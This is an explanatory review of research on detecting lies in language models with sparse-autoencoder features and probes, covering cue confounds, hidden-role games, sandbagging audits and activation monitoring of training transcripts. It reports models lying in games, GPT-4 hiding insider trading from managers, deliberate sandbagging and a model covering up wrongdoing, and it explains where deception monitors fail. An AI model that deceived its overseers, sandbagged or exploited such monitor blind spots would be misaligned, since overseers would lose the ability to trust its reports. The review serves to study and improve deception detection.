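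To test whether the "deception-associated" features of Long and colleagues respond only to the word "dishonest" in the prompt, researchers could tell an honest assistant that a dishonest witness made the statement and ask it for a correct assessment. A feature that activates in this case is probably responding to the word or the topic.

Researchers can paraphrase the lies to remove a suspected cue, such as praise, while keeping the false claim. The results should be easier to interpret for lying than for reasoning, because whether a passage contains reasoning depends partly on its wording, while a false claim that the speaker disbelieves is a lie in any wording. Researchers should also report the average over all the paraphrases, because a few that switch the feature off could be exceptions.

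**Separate lying from its topic and from falsehood.** Some texts are about lying but contain no lie by the model, and others contain honest errors:

| Text produced by the model | About lying | Contains a falsehood | The model lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate summary of a novel about a con man | Yes | No | No |
| An accurate quotation of a false alibi | Yes | Yes | No |
| A sincere mistake about a chemical symbol | No | Yes | No |
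| A false answer to a question it can answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| A true answer that it believes is false | No | No | Yes |

A feature for lying itself should be active only on the texts in the bottom two rows. Researchers can collect sincere mistakes fairly easily from questions that a model consistently gets wrong in the same way under a neutral prompt. True answers that the model disbelieves are rarer, but researchers could look for them by telling the model to lie about the same questions.

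In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probes for Llama 3.3 70B on similar texts. All the texts were harmless, so every flag was a false positive. The probes flagged between 87 and 100 per cent of the replies when the model was being sarcastic, playing a game of "wrong answers only" or reciting a liar's lines as an actor. They flagged less than 36 per cent when it translated or paraphrased a lie for someone else. When it answered as a medieval peasant, the probe trained on role-play flagged 96 per cent of the replies, while the one trained on honest and dishonest instructions flagged 4 per cent.

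Neither probe, then, responds simply to the presence of a lie in the text. The low rates also need careful interpretation. Both probes also did well on replies in the role of a visiting alien, but in the printed example the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so a probe that responds to falsehood would not be expected to flag that reply.

A feature that tracks topic can seem to track lying if the lies and truths differ in topic. For example, a dataset might have 200 lies, 160 about money and 40 about geography, and 200 truths, 40 about money and 160 about geography. If a feature is active on 80 per cent of the money texts and 10 per cent of the geography texts, whether or not they are lies, it will be active on 66 per cent of the lies and 24 per cent of the truths. This gives an AUROC of 0.71, although the AUROC within each topic is 0.5. Researchers can match topic by using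 a lie and a truthful answer to each question, and match length by cutting both answers to the same length.

Matching removes the connection between a cue and lying, and reversing that connection gives a more severe test. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). Their main dataset has truthful answers from a helpful assistant and false answers from the same model playing a role, such as a flat-earther. In a second version, they put both answers after the flat-earther prompt, so the truthful answer is now out of character.

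Another test reverses the link between truth and obedience. The prompt demands an answer in square brackets, and the probe has to compare a correct sum in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe almost always ranks the wrong sum as more truthful. The results for Llama 3.3 70B include:

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same role-play prompt | Obedience reversed |
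|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The bottom row shows the researchers' own probe. In its added training examples, the correct answer always disobeys the prompt, so its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising. Its score with the same role-play prompt is better evidence, because its training data included no flat-earthers or other characters.

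Von Klinski and colleagues count any contradiction of the assistant's usual answer as a lie, even if the model has taken on the beliefs of the character it is playing, so their results are stronger evidence about falsehood than about lying. The results also show that a detector can pass every cue test and still depend on a cue nobody thought to test. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three of their tests with reversed cues, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same role-play prompt.

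### When the cue and the behaviour belong together

A cue can be a real part of the behaviour, so a feature that responds to the cue may also carry other information. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that verbal patterns can be part of how reasoning is expressed, and that their tests do not rule out features that respond to both the patterns and the reasoning.

Studies of reasoning models give this reply some support. *Oops, Wait* (2026) reports that "therefore" and "so" often accompany correct reasoning and "wait" often accompanies incorrect reasoning, though these are only correlations. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one set of features for two models, to find the 50 features that most raised the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lowered it. They then intervened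 by adding each feature's direction to the model's activations while it worked on a problem about prime numbers.

Strengthening many of the features that made "wait" more likely just caused the model to repeat the word. But strengthening some of the features that made it less likely caused the model to return to its first approach, express uncertainty or move to a conclusion. Features closely tied to a cue word can therefore influence more than that word. The evidence is limited because most of it comes from a single problem, and the researchers chose features by their effect on "wait" rather than by whether they activated on it.

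There is also evidence that SAE features respond to more than surface wording. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compares the features active in Gemma-3-27B on an English sentence and on a Russian paraphrase, which share meaning but no words or script, and finds that the two sets overlap substantially. Because this result concerns whole sets of features, a particular "deception" feature could still be one that follows the wording.

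Whether a single feature carries anything beyond the cue is something researchers can measure, by varying the cue and the behaviour independently. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, recommends this for research on reasoning. For lying, this is the same four-group comparison that separates role from falsity, with the cue in place of the role. The average activations here are invented:

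| What the feature responds to | Truth, no cue | Truth with cue | Lie, no cue | Lie with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cue only | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| The cue, and lying a little | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Lying, but only with the cue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

If the original dataset contains only lies with the cue and truths without it, all three features show a difference of 4. Inserting the cue into truthful replies activates the top two, so the test by Ma and colleagues could class both as token-driven, even though a quarter of the middle feature's difference comes from lying. The bottom feature passes the insertion test but fails the paraphrase test. It would miss lies without the cue, but its activation would still be evidence of lying.

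The reply is weaker for lying than for reasoning. Writing "wait" may help a model reconsider a step, so the word may contribute to the reasoning. Flattery doesn't contribute to a lie in this way, because the model can make the same false claim without it. The link between flattery and lying is then a habit of one model or an accident of one dataset, and a detector that relies on it will fail when the habit changes. A fair label for the middle feature in the table would be "praise for the question, slightly stronger in lies", not "deception".

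## Checking the label against new lies

A feature can pass tests for wording and topic and still respond only to the kind of lie researchers collected. If a label such as "deception" is right, the feature should also activate when the model tells other kinds of lies in other settings, and remain inactive when the model is honest in those settings.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

To test the label fairly, researchers need to fix the feature, the tokens, the pooling method, and the threshold above which a reply is flagged as a lie before they look at the new examples. They can then report the share of lies flagged (the hit rate) and the share of truthful replies flagged (the false-alarm rate).

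A high AUROC is not enough, because it does not depend on a threshold. In this invented example, a feature's values have a standard deviation of 1 in every group, and researchers set the threshold at 3.33 so that it flags 1 per cent of truths in the original setting:

| Setting | Average on truths | Average on lies | AUROC | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 4 | 0.98 | 75% | 1% |
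| New | 3 | 6 | 0.98 | over 99% | 37% |

The feature ranks lies above truths equally well in both settings. But its values are all 2 higher in the new setting, perhaps because all the texts there are about secrets, so the old threshold flags more than a third of the honest replies.

Hollinsworth and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a probe. They set the probe's threshold on familiar data, then applied it to a model's denials of a hidden goal. The probe caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the truthful denials. The main tests of labelled SAE features have been much less strict.

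### Lies in a hidden-role game

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) adapts the board game Secret Hitler to make language models lie. Players belong to one of two teams, and the smaller team wins if its secret leader becomes president. The researchers wrote the first five rounds and had the model take over in the sixth, as the secret leader and a candidate for president. Two other players ask the model directly which side it is on. The rules forbid lying in speeches but include a statement that nobody enforces this. The model will probably lose if it admits its role, so lying gives it a better chance of winning.

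All 38 models the researchers tested lied at least once. So did all six models tested on a version that replaced the political teams with snails and slugs. These lies are evidently easy to produce, but the study provides little evidence of how often each model lies, because the number of games per model ranged from 2 to 30. A model that lies in a tenth of its games has a 65 per cent chance of lying at least once in ten games. Grok 3 lied in only 2 of its 10. The researchers also told the models to play ruthlessly to win, so they acknowledge that they cannot make claims about spontaneous lying.

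They then looked at SAE features in Google's Gemma 2, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for that family of models. They searched the labels for words such as "deception" and "falsehood", and checked whether the matching features activated on the lies:

| Feature | Label | On most of the lies |
|---|---|---|
| 14971 | Deception and betrayal | Inactive |
| 6442 | Deception and manipulation | Inactive |
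| 1741 | Falsehoods in political speech | Inactive |
| 10248 | Misinformation in news contexts | Inactive |
| 5665 | Secrecy in interactions | Active |

The first two results are the strongest evidence against the labels. A feature for deception and betrayal would be expected to activate on lies in a parlour game, while a feature for misinformation in the news might not. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't give activation values or say how many lies they checked, so it is unclear how consistently the features failed to activate.

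The active feature does not show that its label is correct either. The game is about secret roles, so a feature for secrecy would probably be active whether the model lied or confessed. Researchers could test this by comparing these games with ones in which the secret leader admits its role, and with ones in which a model on the larger team truthfully says it is on that team. They need such honest games to measure the false-alarm rate, which is how often the feature is active when the model is telling the truth.

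DeLeeuw and colleagues also checked the features on replies from an earlier experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 played a stockbroker, traded on inside information and hid this from its managers. The features were mostly inactive there too. But GPT-4 wrote these lies and Gemma only processed the text, so this result is not evidence about what happens inside Gemma when Gemma lies.

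The researchers tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by adjusting features in an SAE from Goodfire, whose software can set a feature anywhere from −1 (suppressed) to +1 (its maximum). They adjusted more than 100 features, many of them chosen because their labels were about deception. With "tactical deception and misdirection methods" set to either −1 or +1, the model still claimed to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs. Adjusting a feature for bananas, however, did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

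The paper's main text reports that suppressing deception features never produced an honest answer, but its appendix describes some exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, though the text became much less coherent. Turning up the feature labeled "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise would not. One of the few features that could make the model confess had a label about grammar, "Articles and linking words in formal declarations". Turning it up produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies.

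If the deception features were already inactive when Llama lied, as they were in Gemma, suppressing them would change nothing. DeLeeuw and colleagues do not give activation values for Llama, so it is unclear whether the features were inactive or were active but had no effect on the lie.

### Separating trades from refusals

DeLeeuw and colleagues report more success when they ignored the labels. They wrote 149 prompts that tempt a Llama model to trade on inside information, and sorted its replies into trades, refusals and an intermediate group in which the model finds the trade but does not make it. They ranked the SAE features by the difference between their average activations for trades and for refusals, and plotted the replies with t-SNE, which places those with similar activations close together. Trades and refusals formed separate clusters, and the researchers suggest that the features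 capture patterns of ethical decision-making.

The top features in the SAE for the smaller Llama model suggest a simpler explanation. Their labels are "quantity fields in structured data", "securities market regulation", "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". An order to buy shares contains a quantity and a trading command, while a refusal is more likely to mention the rules. Features for these topics would separate the two groups even if the model had no representation of ethics or deceit.

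The comparison also does not involve lying, since a model that openly makes an illegal trade breaks a rule without telling a lie. In the experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, the model lies later, when it reports to its manager. A test for deceit would use only cases where the model made the trade, and compare reports that admit the inside tip with reports that hide it. Quantities and trading commands would then appear in both groups.

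The claim in the paper's subtitle, that current safety tools are blind, is much broader than its evidence. DeLeeuw and colleagues showed that a few features, chosen by label from particular SAEs, mostly failed to respond to one kind of lie, told under an instruction to win.

### Separating impostors from crewmates

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports better results from a similar game. Five crewmates try to finish their tasks on a spaceship while two impostors try to kill them without being caught. The prompt gives the model its role and the rules but no examples of deception, so the model has to work out when to deceive.

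They chose ten features of Llama 3.3 70B using a different dataset, in which the model answers factual questions while pretending to be honest or dishonest. They then measured how well each feature separated impostors from crewmates in the game, which is the right order for a test of labels.

| Label | AUROC, impostor against crewmate |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
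| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud, or deceptive behavior | 0.675 |
| Descriptions of deceptive or misleading claims in harmful content | 0.638 |
| The assistant explaining its inability to deceive | 0.526 |
| Four labels about the assistant being honest, humble or informative | 0.500 each |
| Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

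Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that two of the ten features detect deception very well. But the median of the ten is only 0.51, and nobody could have predicted from the labels which two would succeed. To confirm these two, researchers would need to test them in a third setting with a fixed threshold.

The feature at the bottom of the table separates the groups fairly well, but in the wrong direction. It is usually more active in crewmates, so a monitor that trusted its label would mostly flag innocent players. The researchers do not say whether the top feature's score of 0.967 means that this honesty feature was more active in crewmates, as its label suggests, or in impostors. The four scores of exactly 0.500 probably mean that those features were never active, so every comparison was a tie.

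A larger problem is that the test compares roles rather than lies. An impostor's prompt contains the words "You are an Impostor", and a feature that responds to those words could get a perfect score without responding to any lie. Impostors also sometimes tell the truth to gain trust, and 77 per cent of all actions in the game are not speech. The researchers acknowledge that their methods may be detecting the role names. They had a language model rate how much each player was lying on each turn, but used these ratings for probes rather than for the SAE features. They could have held the role fixed by comparing an impostor's lies with the same impostor's truthful statements.

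Steering did not work here either. Small adjustments to the features left the impostors playing as usual, and large ones made their output incoherent.

### Why a deception feature can stay silent

One explanation is that the feature responds to text about deceit. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest this for the feature that scored 0.182, because crewmates spend much of the game working out who is lying. A liar has good reason to avoid that subject. In *The Secret Agenda*, Gemma's speech as the secret leader begins "Let me be unequivocally clear: I am a Liberal" and then praises transparency. A feature for discussion of honesty could easily be more active in this speech than one for discussion of deception.

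This explanation fits DeLeeuw and colleagues' results only if they measured the features on the speech alone. Their prompt includes a passage on the law against deception in speeches, where a feature for that topic should have been active.

Another possible problem is that general text collections contain little model dialogue, so an SAE trained on them may never learn a feature for the model's own lies. This could apply to some SAEs but probably not to Goodfire's. According to *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging*, Goodfire trained its SAE for Llama 3.3 70B on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of conversations between people and language models. Many of its labels therefore begin with "The assistant". Yet steering failed in Llama too, and most features with such labels scored close to 0.5 in the Among Us game. Conversations with models may contain few lies that the model represents as untrue,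 so training on dialogue doesn't guarantee a feature for lying.

A less obvious explanation is absorption, a term that Chanin and colleagues introduced in *A is for Absorption*. A general feature can fail to activate on some of the cases it should cover because a narrower feature has taken them over. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a model represents every lie with a direction `g`, and adds a second direction `n` when the lie is about its own identity. Both have length 1 and they are at right angles, so the activation for an identity lie is `g + n`. An SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

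```
two features, "lying" and "identity":   1 · g  +  1 · n        penalty 2λ
one feature, "lying about identity":    √2 · (g + n)/√2        penalty 1.41λ
```

Both ways rebuild the activation exactly, but using one feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty, so training favours it. The general lying feature then activates on every lie except those about identity. The encoder can easily produce this pattern if the general feature's row is `g − n`, whose dot product with the activation is 1 on an ordinary lie and 0 on an identity lie.

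The general feature's top activations would still look convincing, because everything that activates it is a lie. But it would not activate in a hidden-role game, where the central lie is about identity. The narrower feature might have a label about roles or games, so a search for "deception" would miss it.

DeLeeuw and colleagues did not test for absorption, so it is only one possible explanation of their results. Researchers could look for it by listing the features active on the missed lies and comparing their directions with that of the silent feature. In the example, the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. Researchers could also train a probe on the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, `x − x_hat`. If this probe detects the lies, the SAE leaves out some of the information about lying.

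### Combining 1,598 features

A classifier that combines many features might catch lies that single features miss. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, mainly study what happens when developers use a lie detector to help label a model's training data, but they also tried building a detector from labelled SAE features. Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful reply and a deceptive one. A reply counts as deceptive if it contradicts information in the prompt. In one prompt, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive reply tells the company's finance chief that nothing unusual has happened.

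The researchers selected 1,598 features whose labels matched a list of about 90 keywords. For each reply, they took each feature's maximum, minimum and average activation, and trained a logistic regression on the resulting 4,794 numbers. The keyword list includes obvious choices such as "Deceit" and "Fraud", but also "Evidence", "Trust", "Accurate" and "Twist". Some keywords are only parts of words, so "Fib" may have matched labels about fibres. A classifier trained on all these features can rely on many that have nothing to do with lying.

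This detector reached an AUROC of 0.903, compared with 0.993 for a logistic regression trained directly on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cundy and Gleave thought the labels might help more when training examples were scarce, because the selected features were already relevant to deception. But the detector trained directly on activations was still much better with only 300 examples.

Some of the gap may exist because the direct detector uses the activation at the last token, while the SAE detector pools over the whole reply. Training the same classifier on 1,598 randomly chosen features would show how much the labels contribute, since a set this large could separate the replies reasonably well even if its labels were useless.

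Both detectors were also trained and tested on the same kind of data. An AUROC of 0.903 shows that these features together carry information about DolusChat lies, but not that their labels hold for other lies.

### Comparing SAE features with probes on new lies

Moustafa and colleagues trained on DolusChat and tested on other kinds of lies, so their experiment comes closer to what a label implies. They used 1,000 examples and one layer of Gemma-2-27B, and trained the same types of classifier on the raw activations and on all 131,072 SAE features. The table gives the AUROC for logistic regression:

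| New kind of lie | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Choosing wrong answers when the context is harmful | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The SAE features did about as well as the raw activations or slightly worse, but neither did well. Three of the four rows are close to or below chance. In the bottom row, both classifiers usually ranked the truthful replies as more deceptive than the lies. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents denials of hazardous knowledge in the opposite way to simple fabrications. The classifiers may instead have learned something about wording, and refusals to discuss hazards may happen to be worded like the truthful replies in DolusChat.

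The activations do contain usable information about these lies. To estimate an upper bound on performance, the researchers asked the model whether its last response was deceptive, then trained a new classifier on the activations from the model's answer, using half of each test set. On the other half, this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.92 with raw activations and almost the same with SAE features. The main difficulty is that what the classifiers learn from one kind of lie does not apply to another.

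The results at a fixed threshold are no better. With SAE features, logistic regression caught 86 per cent of the lies in the top row but only 11 to 29 per cent in the others. Moustafa and colleagues do not report false-alarm rates, but a minimum for the top row can be calculated from their figures. A detector that catches 86 per cent of lies while flagging a share `f` of truthful replies must have an AUROC of at least 0.86 × (1 − `f`). The AUROC is only 0.67, so the detector flagged at least a fifth of the truthful replies even on the kind of lie it handled best.

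They did not test whether the small differences between raw activations and SAE features could be due to chance. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), which studies whether features can detect that a question is answerable, addresses this by training each probe ten times on different samples. It also compares probes with groups of one to five features. To build a larger group, the researchers add each of the 500 best single features to each of the 50 best existing groups, which gives up to 25,000 combinations. A similar search could help find several narrow lying features that together cover what one general feature misses. But with so many combinations, the best group could score well by chance, so it needs to be tested on new data.

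The larger probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained did much better in new settings. On SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent does an ordinary task and sometimes secretly pursues a harmful one, their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that monitored only the agent's actions.

### SAE features in a sandbagging audit

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested probes and SAE features as ways to detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly in tests. A red team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to identify the sandbaggers. To mislead the blue team, the red team also gave some models harmless quirks, such as frequent double negatives. In the first phase, the blue team read transcripts, varied the prompts and used deception probes, but classified only one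 of the five models correctly. The probes flagged one sandbagger, Cedar, but also gave false alarms on models with harmless quirks.

After the game, the researchers examined SAE features in Cedar and in the other sandbagger, Oak. They already knew that both were sandbagging, so the test was not blind. Some of the most active features had labels about programming errors, hedging and refusal, which could make an auditor suspicious. Another feature, "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", was more active in Cedar during the tests than in the original Llama 3.3 70B, but only after the researchers corrected for its lower activity on ordinary conversations. Its activity was only weakly related to the amount of sandbagging. An auditor who checked only the most active features would have missed it.

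During the tests, the original Llama's most active feature was "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although the model had not openly refused anything. This feature was not in the top 20 on ordinary conversations. An auditor might reasonably have concluded that the model was sandbagging, but it was not. The researchers were largely divided on whether SAEs would have helped the blue team.

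Sandbagging also differs from the lies in the other studies. The red team trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so Cedar may give wrong answers without representing them as deceptive. If so, finding that a deception feature did not activate on those answers would not be evidence against its label.

### Monitoring training transcripts

Games and audits use lies that researchers arranged, but developers also want to find lies that nobody planned. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes large-scale monitoring of the model's internal activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for successful answers and actions. It also examines the model's internals in cases where the model covered up wrongdoing, including one that involved access to the correct answer to a task.

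A simple monitor for lying could work like this:

1. Use contrastive pairs of lies and truths to choose a feature or train a probe.
2. Score every transcript, and flag those above the 99th percentile.
3. Have a language model read the flagged transcripts and discard those in which the monitored model was only reading about deception or writing fiction about it.
4. Have people read the rest.

The third step deals with features that respond to text about deceit. An invented example shows why it matters. Suppose 500 of a million transcripts contain a lie. A 99th-percentile threshold flags 10,000 transcripts, however many lies there are. If these include 300 of the lies, only 3 per cent of the flagged transcripts contain one. If the reader then discards 95 per cent of the false alarms and 5 per cent of the real lies, 285 lies and 485 false alarms remain, and the share rises to 37 per cent.

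One of the main reasons for monitoring activations is to catch lies that are not apparent from the text. The filter is a language model that reads only the transcript, so it may discard these lies as harmless. Developers could reduce this risk by having it discard a transcript only when it finds a clear alternative explanation, such as a request for a story.

Developers also can't tell directly from the monitor's flags how many lies it misses. In the example, the 990,000 unflagged transcripts contain 200 lies, or about one in 5,000, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. Developers can instead add transcripts in which they know the model lied and count how many the monitor flags. This gives a hit rate for the kinds of lie they added, but the rate may be lower for kinds they didn't think of.

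## What the feature does inside the model

A feature that activates on many kinds of lies might help to produce them, have no effect on them, or make them less likely. Similarly, a smoke detector is active in nearly every fire but starts none of them, and a detector that triggers a sprinkler helps put fires out.

An SAE has separate weights for what activates a feature (its encoder row) and for what the feature contributes (its direction). It is trained to copy the model's activations accurately, regardless of what the model's later layers do with them. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) points out that the contexts that activate a feature therefore need not match its effect on the output. To learn a feature's computational role, researchers have to measure that effect separately.

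### Attribution, ablation and steering

Researchers first choose an output to measure. Suppose they tell a model to lie and ask for the capital of Australia. They can take the score the model gives "Sydney" as the next token, subtract the score it gives "Canberra", and call the difference `D`. At one token, let `x` be the activation, `f` the feature's value and `d` its direction. Three common measures are

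```
attribution = f × (gradient of D at x · d)
ablation    = D(x) − D(x − f·d)
steering    = D(x + α·d) − D(x)
```

The gradient is a vector of how fast `D` changes with each entry of `x`. Attribution uses it to estimate how much the feature contributes to `D`, assuming that `D` changes at a constant rate as the feature's value goes to zero. Ablation doesn't need this assumption because it removes the feature and runs the rest of the model again. Steering adds the direction with a strength `α` that researchers choose, though in some versions they fix the feature at a chosen value instead.

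Attribution takes much less compute than ablation because one forward pass and one backward pass give the values for every feature. Ablation needs a separate run for each active feature at each token, so a 20-token prompt with 300 active features per token would need 6,000 runs. Templeton and colleagues therefore often used attribution to choose which features to ablate. In their case studies, where they ablated every active feature, the two measures had a correlation of 0.8.

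Attribution fails when the output has stopped responding to small changes. Suppose two features, P and Q, both push the model towards "Sydney", but their combined effect cannot exceed 3, so `D` is the smaller of P + Q and 3:

| Value of P | Value of Q | D | Attribution of P | Ablation of P | Steering P by +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

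In the middle row, P is solely responsible for the lie, but its attribution is zero because reducing P slightly would make no difference. In the bottom row, even ablating P has no effect, because Q is enough by itself. Only ablating both features would show that they matter. Such redundancy is likely when a large SAE splits one concept among several features, as with the eleven "San Francisco" features.

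Ablation also can't measure anything about a feature that is inactive on the text being tested. Steering can, but the effect it produces may never occur in ordinary use. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes five SAE units that never activate. Ablating them changes nothing, but adding their directions with a negative sign strongly changes the SAE's output. The same problem arises when researchers "suppress" a feature by subtracting its direction. If the feature was already at zero, they remove nothing and instead push the activation somewhere the feature would never take it, since the feature can't go negative.

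Strong steering can also damage the model's replies. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that subtracting one feature's direction in the small model Qwen3-1.7B left 90 per cent of replies intact, with varied wording and no repeated phrases. Adding it at the same strength left only 12.5 per cent intact. An automatic detector of degenerate text flagged none of the replies in either case, so a researcher who relied on it could have mistaken the damage for a change in behaviour.

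### Why the most active features can mislead

Templeton and colleagues compared how active features were with how much they influenced the output, using a question that takes several steps to answer. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet the text "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which the model correctly completes with "Sacramento". They measured influence on the difference between the model's scores for "Sacramento" and "Albany", the most likely wrong capital.

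The five features with the largest ablation effects had labels for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which is roughly the chain of facts the answer requires. Most of these would have been hard to find by looking at activity. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active across the prompt, and the California feature was 97th. The ten features with the largest ablation effects included three of the ten most active features and eight of the ten with the highest attribution.

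The researchers also checked whether these features mattered to this question in particular or to any question about Kobe Bryant. When they asked the model for his team's biggest rival, the Bryant and Lakers features still had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. A similar check for lying would compare a lie with a truthful answer on the same subject. A feature for the subject should affect both answers, while a feature that helps produce lies should mainly affect the lie.

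Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. When "Albany" was replaced with another token, the method sometimes found features for trivia questions or for places in general, which may only have steered the model towards naming a city. On some other prompts it found mostly features for the words of the prompt or the answer, perhaps because the important steps happened in layers that the SAE did not cover. The choice of token also matters for studying lying, because comparing "Sydney" with "Canberra" measures what favours the false city over the true one, while comparing "Sydney" with "I" would partly measure what makes the model answer instead of refusing.

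### Steering a model into honesty or secrecy

In the same study, strengthening the "internal conflicts and dilemmas" feature made Claude 3 Sonnet tell the truth instead of falsely claiming to have forgotten a word. Holding a different feature, for openness and honesty, at a fixed value also produced a truthful answer. The honesty feature's label suggests this effect, but few people would have predicted the conflict feature's effect from its label.

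The conflict feature was already active just before the false reply, at a level that did not prevent it. At that level, the feature could have been pushing weakly towards the truth, having no effect, or helping to produce the false reply, with the opposite effect only at higher strength. Setting it to zero would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the model then became more confident in its false claim, the feature had been pushing towards the truth.

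Steering can also make a model plan to lie. When Templeton and colleagues fixed a feature for secrecy or discreetness at five times its maximum, the model planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user and keep a secret. This result doesn't show that the feature causes lies at the much lower values it reaches in ordinary conversations.

A larger test on the same model, in which Anthropic steered 29 features with labels about social bias and politics and measured the model's answers to multiple-choice questions, had mixed results. At moderate strengths, which hardly affected the model's general abilities, some features had the effect their labels suggested. Turning up the feature for an anti-abortion stance raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 per cent. But turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised measured gender bias by 10 per cent and age bias by 13 per cent.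 The anti-abortion feature also changed answers about immigration by about 22 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for a feature about immigration. The researchers sampled only ten answers to each question, so small differences could be noise, but these gaps are fairly large.

### Features that mark errors without changing them

Some features carry information about the output but hardly influence it. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for features linked to wrong answers in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They sorted multiple-choice questions by whether the model was right and by how confident it was, measured by how its probability was spread over the four options. They found features for incorrectness by comparing confident wrong answers with confident right ones, and features for uncertainty by comparing uncertain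 right answers with confident right ones.

They then set features to zero one at a time, at the last token of the question. In Llama, 68 per cent of 137 incorrectness features produced almost no change in accuracy, and the average change was −0.03 percentage points, or about two questions in 7,000. In Gemma, 42 per cent of 195 features produced no change, and the average change was −0.01 points. So the conclusion that most of these features are inert holds for Llama but is less clear for Gemma, where most features changed accuracy at least slightly.

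By contrast, ablating a single uncertainty feature in one of Llama's last two layers could lower accuracy by as much as 10 points. A third group of features was associated with both uncertainty and error. Ablating 55 of these together raised Llama's accuracy from 61.9 to 63.0 per cent, while ablating random features chosen by the same screening gave 62.0. Ablation can therefore produce measurable effects in this setting, which makes the null result for incorrectness features more informative.

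There are still reasons to be cautious about this result. The incorrectness features were weak markers, since a classifier trained on them predicted errors hardly better than chance. Patel and colleagues did not correct for testing thousands of features, so some may have been flukes. Average accuracy can also hide an effect, because a feature that corrects ten answers and spoils ten others leaves the average unchanged. And a feature might represent an error that earlier layers have already made, in which case removing it probably wouldn't restore the right answer.

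In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) used a more sensitive measure, the margin between the model's scores for different answers. They studied smaller Gemma 3 models and first discarded features that responded to the format of the question or the order of the options. The remaining error features shifted the margin more than random features did and corrected wrong answers more often, though still rarely. The direction of a feature's effect was not stable when the researchers reordered the options or changed the format without changing the meaning. These features have some effect, but a label such as "causes wrong answers" would not fit them.

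Even when a label accurately describes when a feature activates, changing the feature may not affect the model's output. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small models on artificial languages with grammars they wrote themselves, so they knew which properties of the text mattered. One feature was active only on adjectives. They fixed it at ten values between the negative of its maximum and its maximum, and the share of adjectives in the output hardly changed. Another feature activated when a formula needed exactly one more part to be complete. The model still added the correct number of parts when they fixed this feature at its maximum, at zero or at the negative of its maximum. Inaccurate labels probably don't explain these results, but larger models may behave differently because these had only two layers.

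A model can also make errors without lying, and a feature involved in lying might have a larger effect than one that only accompanies mistakes. To test this, researchers could run the same ablations on questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to lie.

### Removing deception features from a small model

Kapelko ablated features chosen for deception in DistilGPT-2, a language model with only 82 million parameters. In each of ten cycles, Kapelko deleted up to 50 features with the highest maximum-over-mean score. Kapelko then fine-tuned the model on false statements alone and measured the score again.

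The score fell after each ablation and recovered during fine-tuning, often rising above its earlier level. Over the ten cycles, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concludes that deception is spread throughout the model and linked to its general language ability, so when researchers remove some of the features involved, other parts of the model produce it instead.

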